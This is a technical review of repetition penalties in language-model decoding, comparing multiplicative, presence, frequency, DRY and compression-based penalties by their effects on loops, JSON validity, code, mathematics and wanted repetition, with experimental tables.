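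The table shows the seen token's probability in each case, counting only these two tokens.

| Penalty | Logits 20 and 18 | Logits −5 and −7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Multiplicative, 1.1 | 0.545 | 0.818 |
| Multiplicative, 1.3 | 0.068 | 0.622 |
| Presence, 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Hollows found that 17% of the logits of seen tokens were positive in GPT-2, compared with 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A penalty of 1.3 therefore multiplies most of these logits in GPT-2 and divides nearly all of them in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

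To isolate the effect, Hollows ran each of five models twice with the same penalty setting, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. With a multiplicative penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, depending on the model. With a presence penalty of 1, none of the 40,000 tokens per model differed.

Those percentages compare two versions of the penalised model, so they don't measure how much text a penalty changes compared with using none. They also overstate how many separate decisions the shift altered, because once two texts diverge, almost every later token differs anyway. In four of the five models, the runs diverged on all 200 prompts, typically within the first ten tokens.

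The zero point also affects how strongly the penalty distorts the text. Hollows scored the penalised texts with the unpenalised model's own probabilities. For GPT-2 Large, a penalty of 1.3 lowered log-probability by 235 nats over 200 tokens. After a shift that moved the model's median top logit to zero, the reduction was 57 nats. Advice such as "use 1.2" therefore doesn't carry over between models, and the penalty strength needs testing on each one.

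### Damage to JSON and code

Structured text has to repeat itself. A JSON file, a common format for passing data between programs, needs the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. Under greedy decoding, a seen token with a positive logit z loses to an unseen rival that is g below it whenever

g < z × (1 − 1/θ)

For a logit of 20 and a penalty of 1.1, the right-hand side is 1.8, so the rival token is chosen instead of the required bracket if the bracket was less than about 6 times as probable before the penalty. With a penalty of 1.3, the right-hand side is 4.6, and the rival can be chosen even if the bracket was 100 times as probable. On Python code from StarCoder2-7B, Hollows found that this formula predicted almost perfectly where the penalty changed the chosen token.

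Hollows then asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON objects that matched 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields an object must have. Validity collapsed somewhere between 1.1 and 1.3:

| Program and penalty | Valid JSON |
|---|---|
| Transformers, none | 97% |
| Transformers, 1.1 | 95.5% |
| Transformers, 1.3 | 23% |
| vLLM, 1.3 | 24% |
| llama.cpp, 1.3, long window | 29% |
| llama.cpp, 1.3, last 64 tokens | 12% |

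The remaining valid outputs at 1.3 in Transformers mostly came from schemas with no required fields, which leave little to get wrong. The short window made the results worse. Hollows explains that it concentrates the penalty on recent tokens, which in JSON are largely the required punctuation. A long window also penalises many of the competing tokens, which probably offsets part of the damage.

A repetition penalty that hardly affects JSON can still harm code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 59% of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval without a penalty and 47% with a penalty of 1.1, an Ollama default that many users never see.

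Larger models may tolerate stronger penalties. Lazaridis and colleagues asked two Gemma 4 models 30 times each for the same long Rust program. The 31B model finished cleanly every time, even with a penalty of 1.3. The smaller E4B model did well at 1.15, but at 1.3 it hit the 4,096-token limit in 22 of 30 runs, and at least 20 of those outputs contained invented or broken code. In one, the model replaced the standard command "writeln!", which it had already used, with the nonexistent "writable!". The researchers suspect that the 31B model scores the correct commands further above the alternatives, but they didn't measure this. A single prompt also can't show that 1.15 is safe in general.

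Other evidence favours repetition penalties. When Chen and Wang generated structured outputs with Qwen3-4B, a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens reduced the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 59 to 22. The share of requested items that the model produced rose from 34% to 53%, and the share of JSON outputs that were valid rose from 27% to 51%, although there were only 45 JSON outputs.

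The two results are compatible. Hollows's model produced valid JSON 97% of the time without a penalty, so adding one could do little but harm. Qwen3-4B often failed because it looped or ran out of space, so a mild penalty prevented more failures than it caused. For structured output, it makes sense to measure the loop rate first and leave the penalty off if loops are rare.

### Applying the penalty to probabilities

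The dependence on the zero point disappears if the program converts logits into log-probabilities before applying the multiplicative penalty. A log-probability is never positive, so the formula always multiplies by θ. This raises a seen token's probability p to the power θ, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The Transformers library has done this in beam search since 2020, but it uses raw logits for greedy decoding and sampling, so the same θ produces a different penalty there.

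At 1.3, this normalised version kept JSON validity at 97%, but it is also far weaker than the ordinary version at the same setting. In the two-token example, it lowers the seen token's probability from 0.881 to 0.877, while the ordinary version lowers it to 0.068. A fair comparison needs settings at which both versions remove the same amount of repetition, and Hollows searched for these on seven models. To match an ordinary penalty of 1.1, the normalised version needed a value between 1.74 and 6.63, depending on the model, and on one model no value up to 10 was enough. It could match an ordinary penalty of 1.3 only on GPT-2 Large.

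The normalised penalty is weakest when a loop is most firmly established. To rank a seen token below an unseen rival, the penalty must exceed ln(p_rival) / ln(p_top). If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.99 and its rival 0.005, the penalty must exceed 5.30 / 0.01005, or about 527.

When both versions removed the same amount of repetition, Hollows found no significant difference in quality. On HumanEval, the model solved 53% of the problems with the normalised version at 6.63 and 47% with the ordinary one at 1.1. But the search had matched these settings on prose, and the normalised version suppressed less repetition on code, which may explain the gap. The main advantage of the normalised version is that the effect of a given setting no longer depends on the arbitrary zero point of the logits. It avoids the collapse in JSON largely because it can't penalise tokens strongly enough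 to cause it.

For stronger suppression, Hollows recommends the subtractive penalties and classes them as immune to both the zero-point problem and the structured-output problem. This is clearly true for the zero point, but the evidence is weaker for structured output because the reported JSON tests cover only the multiplicative penalty and its normalised version. A presence penalty of 1 still ranks a repeated bracket, even a required one, below any unused token whose logit was less than 1 lower, and a frequency penalty grows each time the bracket appears.

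### Bounded and growing penalties

Chen and Wang divide penalties into those with a fixed maximum and those that keep growing as a loop continues. A presence penalty has a fixed maximum because it never subtracts more than β. The multiplicative penalty also has one if the logits are bounded. For example, a setting of 1.1 lowers a logit of 20 by about 1.8, however long the loop continues.

A bounded penalty doesn't remove the lock that truncation can create, in which the loop's next token is the only candidate. It only raises the probability at which the lock sets in. With top-p 0.9, a position locks when the loop token's log-odds reach 2.197. Suppose the penalty lowers only the loop token. A presence penalty of 1 then raises the required log-odds to 3.197, which corresponds to a probability of 0.961. The thresholds for other strengths are:

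| Presence penalty | Loop token's probability needed for a lock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.9945 |

A loop token soon passes these thresholds in most models. In Gemma-2-9B, its log-odds are typically 18 after 200 copies. Breaking the loop at that level would take a presence penalty of nearly 16, which would make ordinary writing impossible.

A frequency penalty over the whole context grows with each copy. Suppose the loop token has a lead of 12 over all unseen tokens combined, measured as the log of their probability ratio. After n copies, a frequency penalty of 0.5 has reduced that lead by at least 0.5 × n. With top-p 0.9, the lock must end once the lead falls below 2.197, which happens by the 20th copy. With a penalty of 0.1, it could take 99 copies. The calculation uses unseen tokens because the loop's other tokens also carry growing penalties.

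A short window removes this guarantee. In a loop of 20 different tokens, each one appears at most four times in the last 64 tokens, so with a frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence, the total penalty on any of them never exceeds 2.

Chen and Wang repeated their lock test on the same eleven models with penalties added. Gemma-2-2B was an exception, so the table lists it separately.

| Penalty, followed by top-p 0.9 | Locked spans, ten models | Locked spans, Gemma-2-2B |
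|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 71% |
| Presence 1 | 77–100% | 19% |
| Frequency 0.5, last 64 tokens | 56–99% | 15% |
| Multiplicative 1.1, last 64 tokens | 31–99% | 7% |
| Frequency, whole context | 0% | 0% |

Even the growing penalty needed time. In Qwen3-8B, locks still formed as late as the 86th copy before the penalty overtook them.

Bounded penalties still prevented many loops when models wrote freely. Qwen3-4B looped in 78 of 500 outputs with its recommended settings, in 44 with a presence penalty of 1 added, and in 24 with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 64 tokens. For the larger Qwen3.6-35B, the counts were 9, 1 and 0 of 200. In free writing, a penalty acts from the first repeat, when the loop token's lead is still small, so a bounded penalty is better at preventing loops than at stopping ones that have already started.

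A frequency penalty grows each time a token is repeated, which makes it reliable against loops but harmful in long texts. If a text has used 60 commas, a frequency penalty of 0.1 subtracts 6 from the comma's logit, which cuts the comma's probability relative to any unseen token by a factor of about 400. The same setting has almost no effect in the first paragraph, so tests on short outputs won't reveal the damage.

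Chen and Wang observed such a drawback on structured prompts. A frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens reduced the number of loops at the length limit from more than 50 to 6 or 7 each for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. But the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced fell from 66% to 43%, and the share of outputs with at least 90% of the items fell from 53% to 8%.

### Altered wording and content

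A penalty can also change ordinary prose. With a penalty of 1.3, Gemma 4 models ended refusals with "I cannot help with thus", because the usual word "that" had already appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues give this as an example but didn't count how often it happened. Fluent text with wrong facts is a more serious problem because it is harder to notice than an odd word, and the clearest evidence for it comes from models that describe videos.

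In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models for repetition. They counted an output as repetitive if any sequence of five tokens occurred twice, which is a much looser criterion than requiring a loop. Changing the sampling settings or rephrasing the prompts made little difference, but the multiplicative penalty reduced repetition. For ShareGPT4Video, a penalty of 1.2 cut the share of repetitive descriptions from 82% to 27%.

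To test whether this made descriptions less accurate, they ran a version of LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 trained only on video data and measured how well its descriptions matched the videos. One measure was CLIPScore, which automatically rates how well text matches images. For the other, a separate text-only model answered questions about each video from the description alone.

| Penalty | Repetitive outputs | CLIPScore | Questions answered correctly | Words |
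|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.2295 | 64.1% | 227 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.2284 | 62.3% | 212 |
| 1.2 | 36% | 0.2261 | 61.2% | 224 |
| 1.3 | 10% | 0.2196 | 59.5% | 225 |

Both measures fell with each increase in the penalty. For example, under greedy decoding, the model wrote "in the black shirt" 13 times in its description of one video. With a penalty of 1.3, it avoided the repetition but mentioned groceries and a phone that were not in the video. The penalty had made the accurate words less likely, so the model used other words instead.

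When the same model answered multiple-choice questions about the videos directly, its accuracy stayed at 79.8% at every penalty strength. A single-letter answer has nothing to repeat, so the penalty never affects it. Standard benchmarks with short answers can therefore make a harmful penalty look safe, and a fair test needs outputs as long as the user wants.

Repetition penalties pose a similar risk for numbers. In *Typhoon OCR 2*, Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026) describe a model that transcribes document pages, mainly in Thai. On an early version, a penalty of 1.1 reduced the number of looping pages only from 64 to 56. They warn that it can also discourage correct repeats, such as the same digit in several cells of a table. They didn't measure how often this happened, but the gain was small and a wrong digit in a table is hard to spot. They got better results from further training,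 which is not a decoding-time method.

### Longer and shorter outputs

A repetition penalty can make a text longer or shorter, partly by changing the probability of the stop token. If the stop token hasn't appeared yet, penalising its competitors makes it more likely, so the text tends to end sooner. Suppose the stop token has a probability of 0.1% at every step, which gives an average length of 1,000 tokens. If all the other plausible tokens have appeared before, a presence penalty of 1 raises that probability to 0.27% and cuts the average to about 370 tokens. The effect is normally smaller because real texts always have some unseen candidates, but with a frequency penalty it increases as the text grows.

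The opposite happens if the stop token counts as seen. Many chat formats end every turn with the same token, including the user's, so if the program counts prompt tokens, the stop token is already penalised when the answer starts. If the token with logit 20 in the earlier example is the stop token and the one with 18 starts another sentence, greedy decoding ends the answer when there is no penalty but continues it with a penalty of 1.3. With a 64-token window, this affects only short answers, because the user's last stop token soon drops out of range. A penalty that counts only the model's own output never lowers the stop token's logit, since the output ends as soon as that token appears.

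In measured results, repetition penalties have both shortened and lengthened outputs. In Hollows's HumanEval runs, a penalty of 1.1 raised the number of completions shorter than 8 tokens from 10 to at least 23 of 164. For LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, which rarely repeats itself, Cao and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.3 made descriptions 48% longer and lowered their CLIPScore by 4.5%. The version trained only on video data kept roughly the same length, and its probability of stopping didn't change at 1.3. The stop token therefore can't account for every change in length. A penalty also changes the content, and a model that moves on to new material may need more tokens to cover it.

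Breaking a loop that would otherwise fill the whole output can shorten the text, but only if the model then finishes. Lazaridis and colleagues tested this on three list prompts that often led the larger Gemma 4 models into loops, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each row of the table covers 48 outputs.

| Model and penalty | Loop to the limit | Endless self-correction | Natural ending |
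|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, none | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 31B, none | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty doubled the number of natural endings in the 26B model. In the 31B model it halved the number of loops, but most of the outputs that no longer looped still ran to the length limit, with continued doubts and corrections. Counting only loops would have made this look like a clear success, so it is worth counting natural endings too. It is also worth checking the finished answers, because an answer that ends naturally can still be wrong.

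### Choosing a strength

Because the best setting varies, people have to tune it, and a score that measures only accuracy gives them no reason to reduce repetition. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, proposed a score that combines the two:

RAP = P × (1 − R)³

P is any ordinary performance measure, and R is the share of the text's characters that belong to immediate repeats, not counting the first copy. In the paper's example, a model correctly names Panama's two currencies but then repeats one of them and adds a row of dots. The answer's accuracy is 100%, but R is 0.373, so the score drops to about 25%.

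The experiments covered twelve open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on question answering and translation, with multiplicative penalties from 1.0 to 1.3. For Phi-3-mini on questions from web searches, the accuracy score was best without a penalty, at 0.264 with 6.07% repetition. The combined score was best at a penalty of 1.1, which removed 98.8% of the repetition and lowered the accuracy score by 1.1%. For Llama-3-8B on a set of factual questions, the penalty with the best combined score removed 93% of the repetition and lowered accuracy by 3.7%.

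The best penalty strength differed between models even on the same task. With a generic prompt, Phi-3-mini's performance on the web questions dropped sharply above a penalty of 1.14, while Llama-3-8B's improved at higher values.

The cube in the formula determines how much accuracy a reduction in repetition is worth. With 6.07% repetition, the formula lowers the score by 17%, but without the cube it would lower it by only 6%. Huang and colleagues preferred the cube because, among five formulas, it gave the largest reduction in repetition minus loss of performance. That criterion gives a percentage of repetition the same weight as a percentage of accuracy, which many users wouldn't do. The score reflects invented words, broken syntax or missing sections only if P measures them. For JSON, P could be the share of outputs that match the schema, and for a long report it could include the share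 of requested sections present.

Sometimes a penalty is the wrong remedy because the problem lies elsewhere. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka suggests first comparing greedy decoding with moderate sampling. If only greedy decoding repeats, the decoding method is probably part of the problem. If every method repeats on many prompts, the model, the data or the prompt template is worth checking. Huang and colleagues' results support checking the template. On both question-answering sets, using each model's own chat format consistently produced less repetition than a generic prompt. Changing the template also doesn't make the wording less accurate, because it doesn't adjust any token's logit.

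## Penalising repeated sequences

A token penalty depends only on whether, or how often, a token has appeared before, so it lowers a comma's logit by the same amount in a new sentence as in a loop. Sequence penalties act on a token only if it and the tokens just before it would repeat a sequence already in the text, so they don't affect most ordinary reuse of words.

### Blocking repeated n-grams

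N-gram blocking prevents any n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, from occurring twice. With n = 4, the program takes the last three tokens, finds every earlier place where the same three occurred, and sets the logit of each token that followed them to minus infinity. If a text has already mentioned "the Bank of England", the word "England" has a probability of zero the next time the text reaches "the Bank of".

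This prevents word-for-word loops completely, but it also prevents the text from repeating names, formulas and refrains when it needs to. Weidmann and colleagues found that blocking lowered the accuracy of a compressed, 4-bit version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 92.1% to 81.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 79.2% to 71.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The mathematics score probably fell more because worked solutions restate numbers and expressions.

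### How DRY works

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", replaces the ban with a penalty that starts small and grows with the length of the repeat. Before each new token, the program does the following for every candidate:

1. It finds the earlier places where the candidate occurred.
2. At each place, it counts backwards to see how many preceding tokens match the end of the current text. The count stops at the first mismatch or at a sequence breaker, such as a newline. The highest count is the match length n.
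3. If n is at least the allowed length a, and the candidate isn't itself a breaker, the program lowers the candidate's logit.

The new logit is

z′ = z − λ × b^(n − a)

The multiplier λ sets the overall strength and the base b sets how fast the penalty grows. The usual values are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. llama.cpp sets the multiplier to 0 by default, so DRY is off until the user raises it. In Debian's manual, DRY comes after the token penalties and before top-k and top-p.

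Suppose every word is one token and a story contains the sentence "The old keeper climbed the narrow stairs." A page later, the text reads "Then the old", and the model is about to repeat the rest. The capitalised "The" is a different token from "the", so the match starts at "old".

| Next token | Match length | Penalty | Odds against an unpenalised token divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
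| climbed | 2 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| the | 3 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| narrow | 4 | 2.45 | 12 |
| stairs | 5 | 4.29 | 73 |
| full stop | 6 | 7.50 | 1,800 |

The phrase "old keeper" can recur freely. If "stairs" has a logit of 12 and the unpenalised word "path" has 9, the penalty lowers "stairs" to 7.71, and greedy decoding picks "path". If the repeated words have high enough logits, the model can still write the whole sentence again, which n-gram blocking would never allow.

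The default breakers are the newline, the colon, the quotation mark and the asterisk. DRY protects formatting by never penalising a breaker and never counting a match across one. In a play script, a colon follows each speaker's name, so the words after it start with a match length of zero. Weidmann and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts for tables and dialogues. Without breakers, DRY penalised a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps, compared with 1.2% with breakers.

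DRY also needs a look-back range, and the documented defaults differ. The code change that added DRY to llama.cpp, *llama : add DRY sampler (#9702)*, set the default to the whole context, while Debian's manual lists 64 tokens. A short range weakens the penalty on long loops because the matching text must lie inside the range. With a range of 64, a 60-token loop can produce a match of only 4 tokens and a penalty of 2.45, and a loop of 63 tokens or more gets no penalty. Setting the range explicitly is safer. The two main evaluations of DRY used ranges of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

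### Evidence for DRY

Weidmann and colleagues ran their main comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompts included long chats, stories, structured documents, copying tasks and ordinary questions with little risk of looping. After tuning every method on separate prompts, they generated 16,566 outputs of up to 256 tokens each, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation.

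The main measure was the suffix-extension rate, which counts only matches of at least four tokens. The table also includes distinct-4, a measure of variety.

| Method | Suffix-extension rate | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 0.958 |
| Presence penalty, 0.5 | 11.2% | 0.959 |
| Frequency penalty, 0.5 | 9.7% | 0.967 |
| Multiplicative penalty, average of 1.1 and 1.2 | 8.3% | 0.969 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 0.975 |
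| N-gram blocking, n = 4 | 4.3% | 0.986 |
| Placebo | 12.1% | 0.957 |

DRY reduced the rate by 47%. The placebo changed logits as often as DRY did but chose the tokens at random, and it had almost no effect. Matching the repeated text is therefore what makes DRY work, and random disturbance of the logits would not have been enough. (A strict block on four-token sequences should leave almost no extensions, so the 4.3% suggests that the measure and the block count matches somewhat differently.)

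The suffix-extension rate favours DRY because it counts nearly the same event that DRY penalises. On another measure, the average length of loop-free text, DRY reached 107 tokens, the multiplicative penalty 137 and the unmodified models 100. Outputs of 256 tokens are also weak evidence about texts of several thousand, where an established loop has much more time to strengthen.

The human study gives more independent support. Annotators compared 600 pairs of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, with three people judging each pair. They rated DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and worse in 7%, with ties in the rest. They saw no clear difference in fluency or formatting. They preferred DRY's formatting to that of a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 in 64% of comparisons, and preferred the multiplicative penalty's in 8%. Several complained that the multiplicative penalty had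 broken bulleted lists or changed speakers' names.

Larger models repeated themselves less, but DRY still roughly halved their repetition rate, from 8.8% to 4.2% on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 7.6% to 3.9% on GPT-OSS-120B, both in 4-bit versions. On the 70B model, DRY left GSM8K at 92.0% and MMLU at 79.1%, within 0.1 points of the unpenalised scores, while the multiplicative penalty lowered the scores to 88.4% and 76.8%. Weidmann and colleagues concluded that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general chat, but later tests on smaller models and other tasks contradict that.

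### The blind spot created by breakers

The breakers that protect formatting also limit DRY's penalty on loops that contain them. Suppose a model keeps writing the log line "retry in 5 seconds", followed by a newline, and each word is one token. When the model is about to write "seconds" again, the match is "retry in 5", 3 tokens long, and the penalty is 1.4. Matching stops at the newline, so the penalty is still 1.4 after a hundred copies. If "seconds" had a probability of 0.999, the penalty lowers it only to about 0.996, and top-p 0.9 still removes every alternative.

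Chen and Wang derived the general limit. If the longest stretch without a breaker has g tokens, the longest possible match is g − 1, and the penalty can't exceed

λ × b^(g − 1 − a)

whenever g is greater than a. At the usual settings, the maximum is 4.29 for a stretch of six tokens and 13.1 for eight. DRY therefore grows without limit only in loops that contain no breaker, assuming an unlimited look-back range.

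To test the effect on the eleven models from their original lock test, they took the first 24 tokens of 40 sentences per model, inserted a colon after every g tokens, and repeated the result many times. Among the spans that locked under top-p 0.9 alone, they counted how many stayed locked with DRY switched on.

| Tokens between colons | Maximum penalty | Still locked with DRY |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
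| 3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.29 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 123 | 0% |

When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans. The colons were therefore responsible, and not the chopped-up sentences.

DRY did very well on ordinary text. In the original lock test, which used mostly Wikipedia sentences, 1,568 of 1,650 spans locked with top-p 0.9, and 21 locked with DRY. But structured output, where loops are most common, is full of newlines, colons and quotation marks, which DRY treats as breakers. In free generation by Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.6-35B, DRY reduced the number of loops from 233 to 109 in 1,780 outputs. All 109 had stretches of at most seven tokens between breakers. The number of loops with stretches of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83, apparently because some outputs that DRY kept out of a long loop fell into a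 short one.

Removing the breakers would close the gap, and it eliminated loops in Chen and Wang's structured outputs. But the share of valid JSON fell from 31% with standard DRY to 18% for Qwen3-4B, and from 27% to 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures come from only 45 JSON outputs per model, though they are consistent with Weidmann and colleagues' finding that DRY without breakers penalises required formatting.

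### Counting repeats as well as measuring them

Chen and Wang's solution is to count how many times the same continuation has occurred. For each candidate, the program takes the last 24 tokens, finds every place in the previous 4,096 where the same 24 tokens occurred, and counts how often the candidate came next. If that count c is at least 2, the penalty is

0.8 × 3^(c − 2)

This gives a penalty of 0.8 for a count of 2, then 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6 for counts of 3, 4 and 5. Breakers don't interrupt the match and aren't exempt from the penalty. In the five-token log line, 24 tokens span almost five copies, so the penalty starts by the seventh copy and reaches 21.6 by the tenth. A required newline that recurs in varied text isn't penalised, because the 24 tokens before it differ each time.

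The count term can work alongside DRY or replace its length-based penalty. Chen and Wang call the combination DRY-C, which applies the larger of the two penalties. They tested both versions on tables, lists, logs and other structured outputs from Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4-mini. Each setting had 1,800 outputs of up to 3,000 tokens.

| Method | Outputs with a loop | Loops that ran to the length limit |
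|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| DRY added | 167 | 150 |
| DRY-C added | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

With DRY-C, loops still started, but in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B they typically ended after five or six repeats. The share of requested items that the models produced stayed within 2.3 percentage points of standard DRY. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with mostly near-identical lines but no exact loop rose from 8.9% to 12.2%, although the share with either kind of repetition fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

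The count term alone produced fewer new items than DRY on four of the five models, by 4.2 to 6.5 points. DRY's length-based penalty discourages even a second copy of a short phrase, while the count term takes effect only after a pattern is established. DRY therefore pushes the model towards new entries, which helps in a long list but is harmful in a calculation.

### Disagreement over mathematics

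Chen and Wang tested accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The length-based penalty lowered it in all four comparisons:

| Model and test | No DRY | DRY | DRY-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

The losses range from 2.5 to 14.2 points. With the count term alone, accuracy stayed within 1 point of the unpenalised model in every case, so DRY's length-based penalty must cause the losses.

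A derivation copies expressions from one line to the next, and DRY penalises such copies from the third token on. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. More often, the same model reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, as it did on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems that it solved without DRY and failed with it. Llama-3.1-8B's failures were mostly wrong final answers.

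These results are hard to square with Weidmann and colleagues' 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Weidmann and colleagues | Chen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Mathematics tests | GSM8K | GSM8K, MATH-500 |
| DRY's look-back range | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Effect on accuracy | −0.1 points | −2.5 to −14.2 points |

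Chen and Wang tested the effect of the look-back range by rerunning MATH-500 with a range of 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points but still scored 9.2 points below its result without DRY. Llama-3.1-8B's score changed by only 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The range therefore explains only part of the loss for Qwen3-4B, the model that writes the longest solutions.

Harder problems explain another part, since both small models lost far more on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. But both papers used GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.1 points on it while the 70B model lost almost nothing. Model size is the most likely reason. A larger model may score the correct symbol so far above the alternatives that a penalty of 1 or 2 doesn't change the choice, much as the larger Gemma 4 model tolerated a strong multiplicative penalty when writing code. Neither paper tested this directly, for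 example by running the 70B model on MATH-500.

Both results can be right, but the advice to leave DRY on by default is too broad. For mathematics on models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, the count term alone is the better choice. For larger models, DRY is worth testing on the hardest problems they will be used for.

### Repetition that the user wants

All these methods treat a long word-for-word repeat as a mistake. Chen and Wang wrote twelve prompts that required one, such as copying a sentence eight times or placing the same chorus after each verse of a song. With DRY, the success rate fell from 95% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% for Qwen3-4B, and DRY-C did no better.

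With DRY, Qwen3-4B still completed 75% of the chorus tasks. The lines of a chorus are short and end in newlines, so they escape DRY's penalty for the same reason that some unwanted loops do.

A stricter test, with sixteen tasks and 160 attempts per model, shows the differences between the methods more clearly. The last column gives the total for both models on four of these tasks, which ask for repeated blocks of short lines.

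| Method | Qwen3-4B successes | Llama-3.1-8B successes | Short-line blocks, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRY | 29 | 17 | 29 |
| DRY-C | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Count term alone | 76 | 62 | 11 |

The models succeeded 126 and 120 times without any penalty. The count term alone recovers about half of the loss because it allows the first few copies. However, it is the worst of the three on blocks of short lines, where breakers protect the text from DRY's length-based penalty.

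The same problem can arise when a prompt doesn't explicitly ask for repetition. In ten data tasks, each record had to include a fixed note of more than 25 tokens. Chen and Wang measured the share of records that were completely correct, without separating missing records from wrong ones. Without DRY, Qwen3-4B scored 37.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 24.8%. With DRY or DRY-C, both models scored zero. Later copies of the note contained extra spaces, which changed the tokens and so avoided the penalty. A reader might not notice the spaces, but a program comparing the records would reject those copies.

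Weidmann and colleagues also tested DRY on copying tasks and texts with refrains, and reported that it reduced the suffix-extension rate. That rate doesn't measure whether DRY preserved the wanted repeats. When a prompt asks for an exact copy, a lower rate may mean that the model failed to produce one. For legal clauses, quotations, song lyrics and data with fixed fields, it is better to check whether the output exactly matches the required text.

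### A penalty based on compression

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, derived a sequence penalty from Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind gzip. These methods save space by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer that records how far back the earlier copy starts and how long it is. A new token takes many bits to store, while a token that extends a repeat takes almost none. The LZ penalty raises each candidate's logit in proportion to the bits it would add, so candidates that make the text more compressible become relatively less likely.

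The program compares the most recent 32 tokens with a window of 512 tokens before them. Suppose it finds a match of l tokens at a distance of d tokens. Each candidate then gets a code length, in bits:

- log₂ V if the candidate isn't in the window, where V is the size of the vocabulary
- log₂ δ if it occurs in the window at distance δ but wouldn't extend the match
- log₂(1 + (d − l − 1) / (l × d)) − 1 if it would extend the match

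The formula omits bits that are the same for every candidate, since adding a constant to all logits changes nothing. This is why the last value can be negative. The program multiplies the result by a strength of 0.15 and adds it to the logit. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, some typical values are:

| Candidate | Bits | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the window | 17.0 | +2.55 |
| 400 tokens back, no match extended | 8.6 | +1.30 |
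| 100 tokens back, no match extended | 6.6 | +1.00 |
| Extends a 10-token match 100 tokens back | −0.9 | −0.13 |

The LZ penalty lowers the logit of the token that extends the match by 2.68 relative to a token outside the window, which divides its odds by about 15. But it also lowers the logit of a common word from 100 tokens back by 1.55, even if that word doesn't extend a match. The LZ penalty therefore combines a presence penalty that fades with distance and an additional penalty for continuing a repeat.

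The penalty also grows far less than DRY's. Lengthening a match from 1 token to 30 at a distance of 100 adds only about 0.14, and the total gap can't exceed roughly 2.7. In Chen and Wang's terms, this is a bounded penalty. With top-p 0.9, a loop would stay locked once every loop token had a probability above about 0.993. Like other bounded penalties, it has to break a loop early, before the loop tokens become too probable.

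Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on contest mathematics and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), at temperatures from 0 to 1 with a limit of 24,000 tokens. They counted an output as degenerate only if a passage occurred at least 20 times and GPT-4o also judged it to be a malfunction. With the penalty, the rate of degenerate outputs was effectively zero even under greedy decoding, and accuracy didn't suffer. Reasoning models usually need a fairly high temperature to avoid loops, so this result matters to developers who need the same prompt to produce the same output.

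Even with the best multiplicative penalty, up to about 4% of outputs were degenerate at low temperatures. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low strengths. In one greedy run with the frequency penalty set to 0.3, QwQ-32B repeated one token until that token's penalty became too large, then began repeating another. The LZ penalty avoids this build-up because it depends on where a token last occurred, not on how often it has appeared.

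The penalty slows generation only slightly, by 0.03% for a 32B model and 0.55% for a 1.5B model in a test with 1,024 tokens of context. Its strength needs careful tuning, since Ginart and colleagues found that 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. They also expect worse results when a user asks for repetition, but they didn't measure this.

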